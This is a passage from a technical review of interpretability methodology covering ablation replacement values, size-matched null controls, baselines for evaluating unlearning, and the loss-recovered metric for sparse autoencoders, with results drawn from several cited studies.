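In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) build the replacement into the search. Their method learns a ranking of a model's components. At each training step, it picks a random number of components to keep, moves the others towards their values on a paired prompt with a different answer, and adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. They call this swap an interchange intervention, which is the same as counterfactual ablation.

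One of their measures, compactness, is the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the original answer to the paired prompt's answer, averaged over circuit sizes with extra weight on small ones. A random ranking of components scores between 0.02 and 0.06. This is far below the 0.5 one might expect from a choice between two answers, because the replaced components all push the model toward the paired prompt's answer. On an addition task, integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path between the two prompts, scored 0.52 when it ranked attention heads and MLP blocks. A simpler method, which uses the gradient at a single point, scored 0.02, no better than a random ranking.

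Zero ablation, which sets activations outside the circuit to zero, doesn't push the model towards the paired prompt's answer. If neither answer is more likely in advance, the model will prefer the original one about half the time, so a random ranking would score around 0.5. A score of 0.52 is about half of the possible improvement over a random ranking that scores 0.02, but only 4% of the possible improvement over one that scores 0.5. Comparing raw scores from the two kinds of ablation would therefore be misleading even if the circuits were equally good.

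### Zero and mean ablation in five models

In other experiments the replacement value matters little. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a question about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of school science questions. The paper first uses zero ablation throughout, then repeats the main experiments with means over corrupted prompts, each changed slightly so that the right answer is different.

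For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated effect. A task's circuit was the set of units selected on at least half of its prompts. They built circuits from whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and, separately, from individual MLP neurons. They used two search methods, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and relevance patching (RelP).

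They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on every task, which gave 180 combinations of model, circuit and task for each search method. For circuits made of components, the accuracy drops under zero ablation and under mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97, whichever search method found the circuits. For circuits made of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 when EAP-IG found them and 0.80 when RelP did.

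A high correlation doesn't guarantee equal effects, since one set of drops could be half the size of the other and still correlate perfectly. The averages are more informative. Necessity in the table below is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of a random set of similar units, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how many more points a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating other tasks' circuits.

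| Circuit and search method | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Changing the replacement value does not alter the paper's main conclusion that component circuits are barely specific to their task, while neuron circuits are clearly specific. The search method makes a much larger difference than the replacement value. With zero ablation, the necessity of component circuits is 0.56 with EAP-IG and 0.11 with RelP. The two methods selected quite different components for the same task.

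The agreement is weaker for individual models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the specificity gap of EAP-IG's neuron circuits was 19.9 points with zero replacement and 32.2 with mean replacement, over 60% larger. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, the necessity of RelP's neuron circuits fell from 0.49 to 0.36. A study of only one of these models would need to account for the replacement value when reporting the size of the effect.

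Necessity and the specificity gap both subtract one ablation from another that uses the same replacement. If writing zeros lowers the model's accuracy by ten points wherever the researcher writes them, those ten points cancel. A study that reports only the drop from the intact model would include them in its effect, so the result may not extend to such studies.

The other reason is that some of these ablations were so severe that the replacement value may hardly have mattered. On a typical addition prompt, the components EAP-IG selected in Gemma 2 2B included about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Without them, the model will probably fail at addition under either replacement, so zero and mean ablation will both produce a near-maximal drop in performance. Such cases can raise the correlation, but they don't show that the two methods would give similar results for a milder intervention.

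### Counterfactual, mean and zero ablation in Qwen2.5-32B

Effect sizes look less reassuring in a comparison with counterfactual values. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use separate neurons for language and for formal, physical and social reasoning, as human brains use separate networks. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. For each task, they picked the top 0.1% of MLP neurons by estimated effect, then ablated those neurons while the model did a different task. If the four domains use separate neurons, the ablation should hurt other tasks in the same domain much more than tasks in other domains.

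Their main experiments used counterfactual values. To check that the pattern did not depend on this choice, they repeated the test with means and zeros on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each cell below gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
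| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The first number is larger than the second in all twelve cells, so the qualitative claim holds with every replacement. But within the same domain, counterfactual values did three to eight times as much damage as means. Han and colleagues expected counterfactual values to do the most damage because such a value pushes the model towards the wrong answer, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

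The method of selecting neurons probably adds to the difference. Han and colleagues ranked neurons by a gradient estimate that used counterfactual values as the replacement, so they chose the neurons for which that replacement should matter most. Ranking with zeros or means might have selected other neurons and produced larger drops when those neurons were set to zero or to their means.

When the team ablated language neurons during tasks from other domains, counterfactual values did less damage than means or zeros. The two versions of an arithmetic problem differ in a number but share their grammar, so a neuron that tracks grammar will have almost the same value in both. Swapping one value for the other changes the neuron very little, while a zero or a mean over varied texts changes it more. This may explain why language neurons look so selective with counterfactual values. Ablating them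 this way does 49 times as much damage inside their domain as outside it, compared with about 10 times with means.

The ranking of domains by performance drop also depends on the replacement value. Formal reasoning drops most under counterfactual and mean ablation, but language drops most under zero ablation. Physical reasoning drops far more than social reasoning with counterfactual values and very slightly less with means. Ablating social neurons harms social tasks more than ablating neurons from other domains does. This difference is significant with means (p < 0.0001) but not with counterfactual values (p = 0.066), although the drops are smaller with means.

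### When to expect a large difference

Units P and Q showed that the gap between zero and mean ablation depends on the constant part of the output. It can also depend on how many parts the researcher ablates at once. Suppose $n$ parts write to the same direction of the residual stream, each with mean $\mu$ and independent variation with variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared change to the stream is then

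$$\text{zero: } n^2\mu^2 + n\sigma^2 \qquad \text{mean: } n\sigma^2$$

and the ratio between them is $1 + n\mu^2/\sigma^2$. If $\mu$ is half of $\sigma$, zero ablation of one part causes 1.25 times the squared change that mean ablation does. For a hundred parts the factor is 26, because the constants add up while the independent variations partly cancel. If the constants instead point in random directions, they cancel as well, and the factor stays near 1.25 on average. Ablating many parts therefore makes the choice between zero and the mean more important only when their constants reinforce each other.

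The neuron circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* seem to fit the formula, but they are weak evidence that having fewer neurons makes zero and mean ablation agree more closely. Including only neurons selected on at least 75% of prompts, rather than 50%, made the circuits five to ten times smaller, and the correlation between zero and mean ablation rose from 0.86 to 0.98 with EAP-IG and from 0.80 to 0.97 with RelP. But ablating smaller circuits also does less damage, and the two methods will give similar results for circuits that hardly matter.

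Resampling many parts at once has a similar problem even when their outputs average zero. If all the inserted values come from a single prompt, they encode the same wrong athlete or name, so their variations are not independent and add up as constants do. This helps explain why resampling did so much harm in the sports test, where the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit. Drawing each part's value from a different prompt would avoid some of this reinforcement, but it would also give the model contradictory information.

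The measure of performance can hide or magnify these differences. Accuracy changes only when another answer overtakes the right one, so it may not show moderate differences between replacements. Logit differences reflect every change, but they have no upper limit. Arora and colleagues also report faithfulness averaged over circuit sizes. Circuits that matched the intact model at every size would score about 1. On the official benchmark, their method averaged 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. Scores that far above 1 mean that many circuits exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer, and very high values at some sizes can offset poor ones at others. A random ranking scores about 0.25 only because the largest circuits contain nearly the whole model.

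Claims that compare large groups of units have been the most robust to the choice of replacement value. The contrast between component and neuron circuits remained when the replacement value changed, as did the contrast between tasks inside and outside a domain. Both contrasts are based on averages over many tasks. Rankings of single components are less reliable, as Li and Janson's GPT-2 test and the single attention head example showed.

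Claims about the size of an effect need the most care, especially when someone uses an ablation result to plan the removal of a capability. For someone planning to delete the formal-reasoning neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the relevant figure is the 6.2 points that other formal tasks lost under zero ablation. The 32.9 points lost under counterfactual ablation reflect how much false information in those neurons can lower performance, and using that figure would overstate the effect of deleting them about fivefold.

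## Controls that do equal damage without aiming at the capability

Han and colleagues set the formal-reasoning neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to zero, and accuracy on other formal tasks fell by 6.2 points. Some of that loss may have nothing to do with formal reasoning, because changing the residual stream by the same amount at the same place might lower accuracy regardless of what the change contained. Tasks in other domains lost only 0.7 points, which argues against general damage unless those tasks are harder to disrupt. A matched null tests for general damage by keeping the task and changing the intervention. It disturbs the model as much as the real ablation, in the same place, without targeting the capability under study. The drop it causes is a second baseline, and only damage beyond it counts as evidence about the ablated part.

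### A perturbation of the same size

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) built such a control for MambaVision, a family of image classifiers. MambaVision combines information from different parts of an image using attention blocks and Mamba blocks. Mamba is a newer mechanism that scans the image patches in sequence. Kousar and Zia tested three sizes of the model on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

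They first recorded each block's average output $\bar{x}$ over 256 images. Replacing the output $x$ with this average adds a perturbation $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. Each null adds a scrambled version of the same perturbation:

$$\text{real: } x + \Delta \qquad \text{shuffled: } x + \Pi\Delta \qquad \text{sign-flipped: } x + S\Delta$$

Here $\Pi$ rearranges the channels (the entries of the vector) in a random order, and $S$ reverses the sign of about half of them at random. If $\Delta$ is (3, 0, −4), shuffling might give (−4, 3, 0) and sign-flipping (−3, 0, −4). All three vectors have length 5, so the disturbance stays the same size but no longer matches what the block computed. A given shuffle applies to every image and every patch, and Kousar and Zia averaged the damage over ten shuffles per block. The content effect is then

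$$C = \text{damage from the real ablation} - \text{damage from the null}$$

The table shows some of the single-block results, in percentage points of accuracy. A positive value means the real ablation lowers accuracy more than its size and position explain. DeiT-Small and Swin-T, image models that use only attention, served as controls.

| Block | Damage, mean ablation | Damage, shuffled null | Content effect |
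|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, first attention block of stage 2 | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| MambaVision-T, last attention block | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |
| DeiT-Small, first layer | 1.36 | 10.11 | −8.75 |
| DeiT-Small, second layer | 9.66 | 5.44 | +4.22 |
| Swin-T, fourth block | 1.92 | 0.92 | +1.01 |

The first block in the table does more damage than any other in MambaVision-T when ablated, so it would rank as the most important in an ordinary analysis, but the scrambled perturbation did at least as much damage. Kousar and Zia conclude that the block's rank reflects a large perturbation at a sensitive position. Averaged over the model's 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. This interval lies within the margin of ±0.10 points that they had set before the main runs. They used a margin because a non-significant difference would not have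 shown that ablation and the scrambled perturbation did equal damage.

The controls show that the test can detect content when it is there. Real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than their nulls in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. But in DeiT-Small's first layer, the null did far more damage than the real ablation, which suggests that shuffling can be harmful by itself. It can move large values into channels that normally hold small ones. The sign-flip null avoids this by keeping each channel's magnitude, and in MambaVision-T it gave nearly the same average content effect as shuffling, −0.005 points. But it is a weaker null, because about half of the channels change exactly as they do in the real ablation.

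Averaging over blocks can also hide large effects of opposite sign. DeiT-Small's average was only −0.11 points, although its layers ranged from −8.75 to +4.22. MambaVision-T's per-block results are therefore more informative than its average, and no block's content effect exceeded 0.19 points in either direction.

### Small damage and small differences

An absolute margin favours models whose blocks do little damage. A block that costs 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of a full point, and the average block cost 0.34, 0.21 and 0.11 points in the three MambaVision models, against 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small. Kousar and Zia therefore also scaled the content effects by the damage:

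$$R^2 = \frac{\text{total of the squared content effects, less sampling noise}}{\text{total of the squared damage}}$$

Both totals are sums over all the blocks in a model, and a block adds nothing to the numerator if its squared effect is no larger than its noise. $R$ is 0 if the nulls reproduce all the damage and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage. It was 0.20, 0.42 and 0.25 in the MambaVision models, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small. Individual MambaVision blocks matter little, but by this measure the share of the damage that depends on content is about as large as in Swin-T, an ordinary attention model.

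Kousar and Zia also tested resampling, which replaces each block's output with the same block's output on another image. It ranked MambaVision-T's 12 blocks nearly the same as mean ablation did, with a correlation of 0.96, but it did significantly more damage in seven blocks and significantly less in none. More damage is expected from the earlier formulas, because resampling produces twice the average squared change that mean ablation does. Resampling is therefore useful for checking a ranking but not as a size-matched null.

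The mean used for the ablation also affects the comparison. When Kousar and Zia enlarged the images from 224 to 384 pixels and recomputed the means, the average content effect was +0.23 points. With the old means, it was −0.005. The outdated means added an irrelevant error to both the real perturbation and the null, which hid the difference between them.

Even a well-chosen null matches only the size and position of the perturbation. If later layers are unusually sensitive to the directions in which a block normally writes, the effect of that sensitivity is counted as content, whether or not the block carries useful information.

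### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2

A more basic problem is that the code may not ablate the intended part, as Huang (2026) found in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* An attention block in GPT-2 small joins the outputs of its 12 heads into one vector and multiplies it by a matrix, the output projection, which mixes them. A program that Huang audited zeroed the entries at one head's position in the vector after this multiplication, when every entry can contain contributions from all 12 heads, so it removed an arbitrary slice of the mixture. The hook (the code that intercepts an activation) has to act before the projection.

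Huang measured the effect of ablating each of the model's 144 heads, once with each hook. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap.

Using the correct hook, Huang looked for heads that help the model copy. Each prompt had four random words followed by the first three again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and tested them on another 100. The off-target task was simple addition.

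GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and 0.0% of the addition prompts. Since its addition accuracy was already zero, accuracy could not show whether an ablation made the model worse at addition. For all the comparisons, Huang used the log-probability of the right answer, which could still fall. Before any ablation, it averaged −0.83 on copying and −7.44 on addition.

On the new copying prompts, the five heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats (natural-log units), equivalent to cutting the probability of the right word by about a third. Huang compared this with the effects of 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 layer-matched sets, which had the same number of heads in each layer as the original five but included none of them. Layer-matching mattered because four of the original five were in the first two layers, where a disturbance can affect nearly everything that follows.

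| Heads ablated | Average effect on copying | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 | |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

No control set did as much damage as the selected heads, which gives p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws. This is good evidence that the heads matter for copying, but not that they matter only for copying. To test that, Huang subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying, which left 0.139 nats. Their effect on addition must therefore have been about 0.27 nats. Accuracy would have shown no damage to addition, so any fall in copying would have looked entirely specific to copying.

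Random sets had an average specificity of 0.011 nats, and they reached 0.139 often enough to give p = 0.078. After committing to report the outcome, Huang reran the experiment once with 500 examples per task. The selected heads still damaged copying more than either kind of control did, but their specificity fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, the selected heads were clearly more specific than random sets (0.492 nats, p = 0.001), so the failure may be limited to GPT-2 small and these two tasks.

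Huang used only zero ablation, so part of the effect may come from removing the heads' constant outputs. The control heads matched the target heads in number and layer but not in how much they wrote to the residual stream, so zeroing them may have caused a smaller perturbation. Kousar and Zia's null removes that difference, but it cannot show whether another head would have mattered just as much. Researchers need both controls to show that the effect is not just due to the size of the perturbation and that the target heads matter more than others.

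### Random sets and lost capacity

Ablating a tenth of a model's components will probably make it perform worse, whichever components they are. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* controls for this by also ablating a random set of components from outside the circuit, with the same numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. Its necessity score measures only the accuracy lost beyond the loss from ablating this random set.

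Suppose the intact model scores 90%, the model without the random set 70%, and the model without the circuit 25%. The circuit's necessity is (70 − 25)/90, or 0.50. Without the control it would appear to be (90 − 25)/90, or 0.72, because that calculation includes the 20-point drop that removing the random set also causes.

Matching the control to the circuit by component type makes a large difference. MLP blocks are only about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. A random set would consist almost entirely of attention heads, so the circuit might do more damage just because it contained more MLP blocks. Matching is impossible when a circuit contains most of a model's MLP blocks. If it contains 20 of 26, only six remain for the control.

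Comparing against a random set also doesn't distinguish a specialised part from one that every task needs, since ablating either would do more damage than ablating a random set. The paper therefore also ablates other tasks' circuits, and most of its component circuits fail this control. Addition was an exception, as ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

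### Self-repair and group ablation

Later parts of a network sometimes partly compensate for an ablated part, which researchers call self-repair. A small drop in accuracy may therefore mean that the ablated part does little, or that other parts can take over its function. Ablating several parts together helps distinguish these cases because it also removes the parts that would compensate.

Kousar and Zia ablated all the Mamba blocks in each model at once, and then all the attention blocks. The total damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the damage from single ablations. For MambaVision-T, damage was measured in percentage points of accuracy.

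| Blocks ablated | Sum of single ablations | Real ablation, all at once | Null, separate shuffles | Null, shared shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba blocks | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| Six attention blocks | 2.96 | 20.58 | 4.22 | 7.81 |

If ablating several blocks together does more damage than the sum of ablating each alone, that does not by itself show that the blocks can compensate for one another. A network may withstand one disturbance but not six, particularly if they all push the residual stream in the same direction. Shuffling each block separately destroys this alignment, so that null is too mild. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second null that applied the same shuffle to all the blocks in a stage, which kept their perturbations aligned. It did more damage than the first, but the real ablation of the attention blocks did 12.8 points more damage still. Most of the extra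 damage therefore depends on what the blocks compute, as expected if they can partly replace one another.

For pairs of blocks, the choice of null changed the conclusion. In the four attention pairs that interacted most strongly, ablating both blocks did 0.49 to 2.16 points more damage than the two single ablations combined. When the null shuffled the two blocks separately, it showed almost no extra damage, so all of the pairs' extra damage appeared to depend on content. When the two blocks shared one shuffle, the null's extra damage was 0.40 to 1.32 points, and only one pair still showed significantly more damage than its null.

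### Random edits as a null for unlearning

Unlearning changes the weights, so its closest equivalent to a size-matched null is a random change of the same size. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used one to test a simple unlearning method. They fine-tuned a model on a task, subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get a "task vector", and then moved the original model in the opposite direction. For the control, they drew a random vector $z$ for each layer and gave it the length of that layer's task vector $\tau$:

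$$\tau_{\text{rand}} = z \cdot \frac{\lVert \tau \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert}, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

They applied this to CLIP, a family of image models, and tried to remove the ability to do eight tasks, such as reading traffic signs. They used general accuracy on ImageNet as the control. The results below are averages over the eight tasks for their largest model.

| Edit | Accuracy on the tasks to forget | Accuracy on ImageNet |
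|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Negated task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector lowered accuracy on the target tasks by 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for the negated task vector. The comparison is especially convincing because both edits lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, so they match in general damage as well as in original length. There is no comparable control for gradient ascent, which lowered ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%. A random edit that did as much damage to ImageNet accuracy might have ruined the target tasks too.

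A random vector of the same length as the edit may do less damage. When Ilharco and colleagues used the same method to make GPT-2 Large less toxic, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to 16.9. The random vector left both at their original values. This comparison shows that the direction of the edit matters, but the random vector is a weak control because it did no measurable damage. A stricter test would enlarge it until perplexity also reached 16.9, and then count the toxic outputs.

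The random baseline in *Task Vector Bases* (2025) may be even easier to beat. It projects each task vector onto a few random directions before negating it, and the model then forgets almost nothing. But a random projection discards nearly all of the vector. With 100 million weights and ten random directions, it keeps on average one ten-millionth of the squared length, so the model would hardly change unless the result were rescaled.

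### Unlearning an unrelated topic

The other candidate is to run the same unlearning method, for the same number of steps, on a topic unrelated to the capability. This control includes side effects that random noise doesn't produce, such as a method's tendency to scramble internal states or make the model refuse questions. Suppose a model scores 65% on biology questions where chance is 25%, and its score falls to 30% after unlearning biology but only to 60% after unlearning maritime law. Measured against chance, unlearning biology removed 87.5% of the capability and unlearning maritime law removed 12.5%, so targeting biology accounts for the remaining 75 percentage points. The control topic has to be far enough from biology, since unlearning chemistry would also target some biology knowledge.

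For image unlearning, *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) similarly recommends comparing methods said to cause forgetting by perturbing the training data against three kinds of baseline: retraining, the same updates without the perturbation, and simple gradient-based controls. It also recommends matching the number of steps and reporting the size of the perturbation actually applied.

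According to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), most evaluations of language-model unlearning measure forgetting on a chosen set of questions and retention on unrelated tasks. Li and colleagues, for example, compared CUT with other methods aimed at the same material and used MMLU to measure retention. Such evaluations use the unrelated tasks as controls, but they don't compare the edit with a control edit that wasn't aimed at the capability.

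Control tasks are often enough when the results are extreme. In Pan and Wang's experiment, RMU brought biology accuracy close to chance and barely changed MMLU accuracy. General damage can hardly explain that pattern. Gradient ascent brought both scores down to chance, so general damage could explain its whole effect. Intermediate results are harder to interpret. SCRUB lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy by 20.3 points on biology and 4.8 on MMLU. If accuracy on the biology questions is more easily damaged than accuracy on the average MMLU question, an untargeted edit that lowered MMLU by 4.8 points might lower biology by 10 or 15, and only a matched null could show the actual drop.

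Better control questions can help distinguish the loss of targeted knowledge from broader damage. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tests whether a model has forgotten the Challenger disaster, and includes questions in the same form about unrelated subjects, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres. If the model also fails those, the unlearning method may have damaged its ability to answer that kind of question rather than its knowledge of the disaster.

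A null also needs to match the edit strength at which researchers report the result, because an edit that looks selective at moderate strength may do mostly general damage near complete erasure. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) calls an edit selective when performance on the removed task falls much faster than on the controls. As its edits approached complete erasure, the last eight points of forgetting came with a 25-point drop on the control task.

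### Random regions as a null for location

Some unlearning methods update only the weights that seem to store the target knowledge. The matching control runs the same training on a random region of the same size. *SoK* describes controlled experiments in which updating randomly selected regions worked equally well. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that even confining updates to the region known to hold the knowledge did not necessarily give a better balance between forgetting and retention. However, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robustness of unlearning varies greatly with the method used to locate the components. Two regions can therefore score similarly at first but differ in how well the unlearning lasts.

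A random region is a control only for the claim about where the knowledge is stored. The training still targets the forget set, so equal success in the random region and the localised one would not suggest that the fall in performance was general damage. Nor would it prove that the knowledge was spread evenly, because the localisation method may have picked the wrong weights. *LACUNA* (2026) addresses this problem with localisation by using a test model in which the researchers decide where the knowledge will go before training. They can then check a localisation method against a known answer, instead of against another method that may share its errors.

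## Loss recovered and the ablation in its denominator

Researchers sometimes replace an activation with an approximation that should keep its information, rather than ablating it, and measure how much worse the model then predicts text. The result is usually reported as a percentage called loss recovered, with 0% commonly set to the loss under zero ablation.

### Sparse autoencoders

The approximation usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard design. For an activation $x$, the SAE computes

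$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each entry of $f(x)$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction this feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The SAE has many more features than $x$ has entries, but training penalises both the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ and the total strength of the features, so only a few are active on any token. Researchers hope each feature will match a recognisable concept, which single neurons often don't.

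A small squared error doesn't guarantee that the SAE kept the parts of the activation that later layers use. Researchers therefore put $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ while the model runs and measure the cross-entropy loss (CE):

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\text{substitute}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}{CE_{\text{ablated}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}$$

Loss recovered is one minus the share removed, where the share removed is computed on loss with the ablated model as the baseline. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does as much damage as the ablation scores 0%. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that a standard SAE at layer 5 of the small model Pythia-70M scored below zero, which means that its reconstructions did more damage than replacing the activations with zeros.

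### The same substitutes on three scales

Suppose a model's clean loss is 3.0. A good substitute raises it to 3.3 and a poor one to 4.0.

| Ablation that defines 0% | Loss under that ablation | Good substitute | Poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12.0 | 96.7% | 88.9% |
| Mean | 6.0 | 90.0% | 66.7% |
| Optimal constant | 5.0 | 85.0% | 50.0% |

The substitutes and the model's predictions are the same in every row. The poor substitute always adds 3.3 times as much loss as the good one, but with zero ablation as the baseline, their scores are only 8 points apart and both look successful. A model that gave the same probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so the 0% mark in the first row, a loss of 12.0, is worse than uniform guessing.

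An SAE can also score well on the zero scale without carrying any information about the input. If its features never activated, it would output $b_{\text{dec}}$ for every token. If $b_{\text{dec}}$ were the mean activation, the loss would be 6.0 and the score 67%. If it were the optimal constant, the constant that does the least damage, the score would be 78%. When the denominator uses the optimal constant instead of zero, no constant can score above 0%, so any positive score shows that the substitute carries some useful information about the input.

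Changing the denominator cannot change the order of two substitutes at the same place in the same model, but it can if they are at different places. Suppose the original model's loss is 3.0. At one layer, the loss is 3.3 with the substitute and 12.0 with zeroing. At another layer, it is 3.1 with the substitute and 4.0 with zeroing. The first substitute scores 96.7% and the second 90%, although the first raises the loss three times as much.

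### The objection to zero ablation

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, object that zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a very poor substitute can get a high score. Zeroing the whole stream erases all the information the later layers use, including the identity of the current word. Zeroing the output of a single attention head or MLP block removes much less, so the objection is strongest for SAEs trained on the residual stream.

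The largest SAE in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" has 16 million features and reconstructs activations from GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2% with zero ablation in the denominator, which suggests that almost nothing was lost. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times more compute lowers the loss by 0.2 and that zeroing the residual stream raises it by 11. A substitute that raises the loss by 0.2 then recovers 98.2%, but it also cancels the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. With a mean-ablation gap of 3 as the denominator, the score would still be 93%. A better denominator would therefore make the increase in loss more visible, but it wouldn't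 show how much compute is needed to offset it.

### Why the zero denominator survives

Researchers still use zero ablation despite the objection. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, and its loss-recovered score uses zero ablation in the denominator. Mendoza-Smith's 2026 paper uses the same denominator.

Researchers probably keep zero ablation in the denominator for practical reasons. It needs no dataset or fitting, and keeping it lets them compare their scores with earlier ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit the metric to a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, and later papers have reported many results this way. Much of the work also compares SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, where the denominator can't affect the ranking. Most of the main comparisons in SAEBench are of this kind.

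Karvonen and colleagues also give the score limited weight. They regard a good trade-off between few active features and accurate reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. The Matryoshka SAE, a hierarchical design, did slightly worse than some others on this trade-off but did best on several tests of whether an SAE separates concepts cleanly, an advantage that a stricter denominator would not have revealed.

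The denominator matters more when authors divide one score by another. Mendoza-Smith tested SAEs that store only a few weights for each feature. On layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, the most compressed version scored 0.828 and the standard SAE 0.983, which Mendoza-Smith summarises as retaining 84% of the standard SAE's recovery. The shortfalls from a perfect score are 0.172 and 0.017, so the compressed SAE raised the loss about ten times as much. That ratio would be the same with any denominator, because both shortfalls are divided by the same ablation gap, but the 84% depends on the size of the gap. If the gap were a third as large, the scores would be 0.484 and 0.949, and the compressed SAE would retain 51%.

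Comparing scores between models is even harder. The most compressed SAE for layer 12 of Llama-3.2-1B had nearly the same relative reconstruction error as the one for Qwen (0.757 against 0.764) but scored only 0.608. Llama's later layers may depend more on what the SAE left out, or zeroing may do less damage in Llama, so that the same increase in loss lowers the score more. Telling these explanations apart would require the raw losses.

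Reconstruction error also has its own baseline. Mendoza-Smith divides the length of the error by the length of the activation, which is equivalent to comparing the reconstruction with an all-zero one. Gao and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared error of always predicting the mean. Unit P from the earlier example has outputs of 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2. A substitute that always gives their mean, 10, has an average relative error of 1.3% by the first method and an error of 100% by the second.

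### Causal scrubbing and its zero point

Interpretability researchers were already reporting a percentage of loss recovered in 2022, for a different purpose. That year, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan and colleagues, introduced a way to test explanations of how a model does a task. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and specifies which part of the model carries out each step. The test then replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this shouldn't hurt the model's performance.

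Suppose the explanation is that a head only checks whether a string has as many opening as closing parentheses. The head's output on one string should then be interchangeable with its output on any other string with the same result. Parts the explanation treats as irrelevant get their activations from a randomly chosen input. The procedure works backwards from the model's output and makes all these swaps in the same run. If the explanation is right, the loss should stay the same.

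The team chose resampling to test whether an activation carries relevant information, which is different from whether the model could do without the component. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* illustrates the difference with a model trained with dropout that normally relies on one module but switches to a backup when that module's output is zero. Zeroing the module therefore makes it look unimportant, whereas resampling does not trigger the backup, so the damage is visible.

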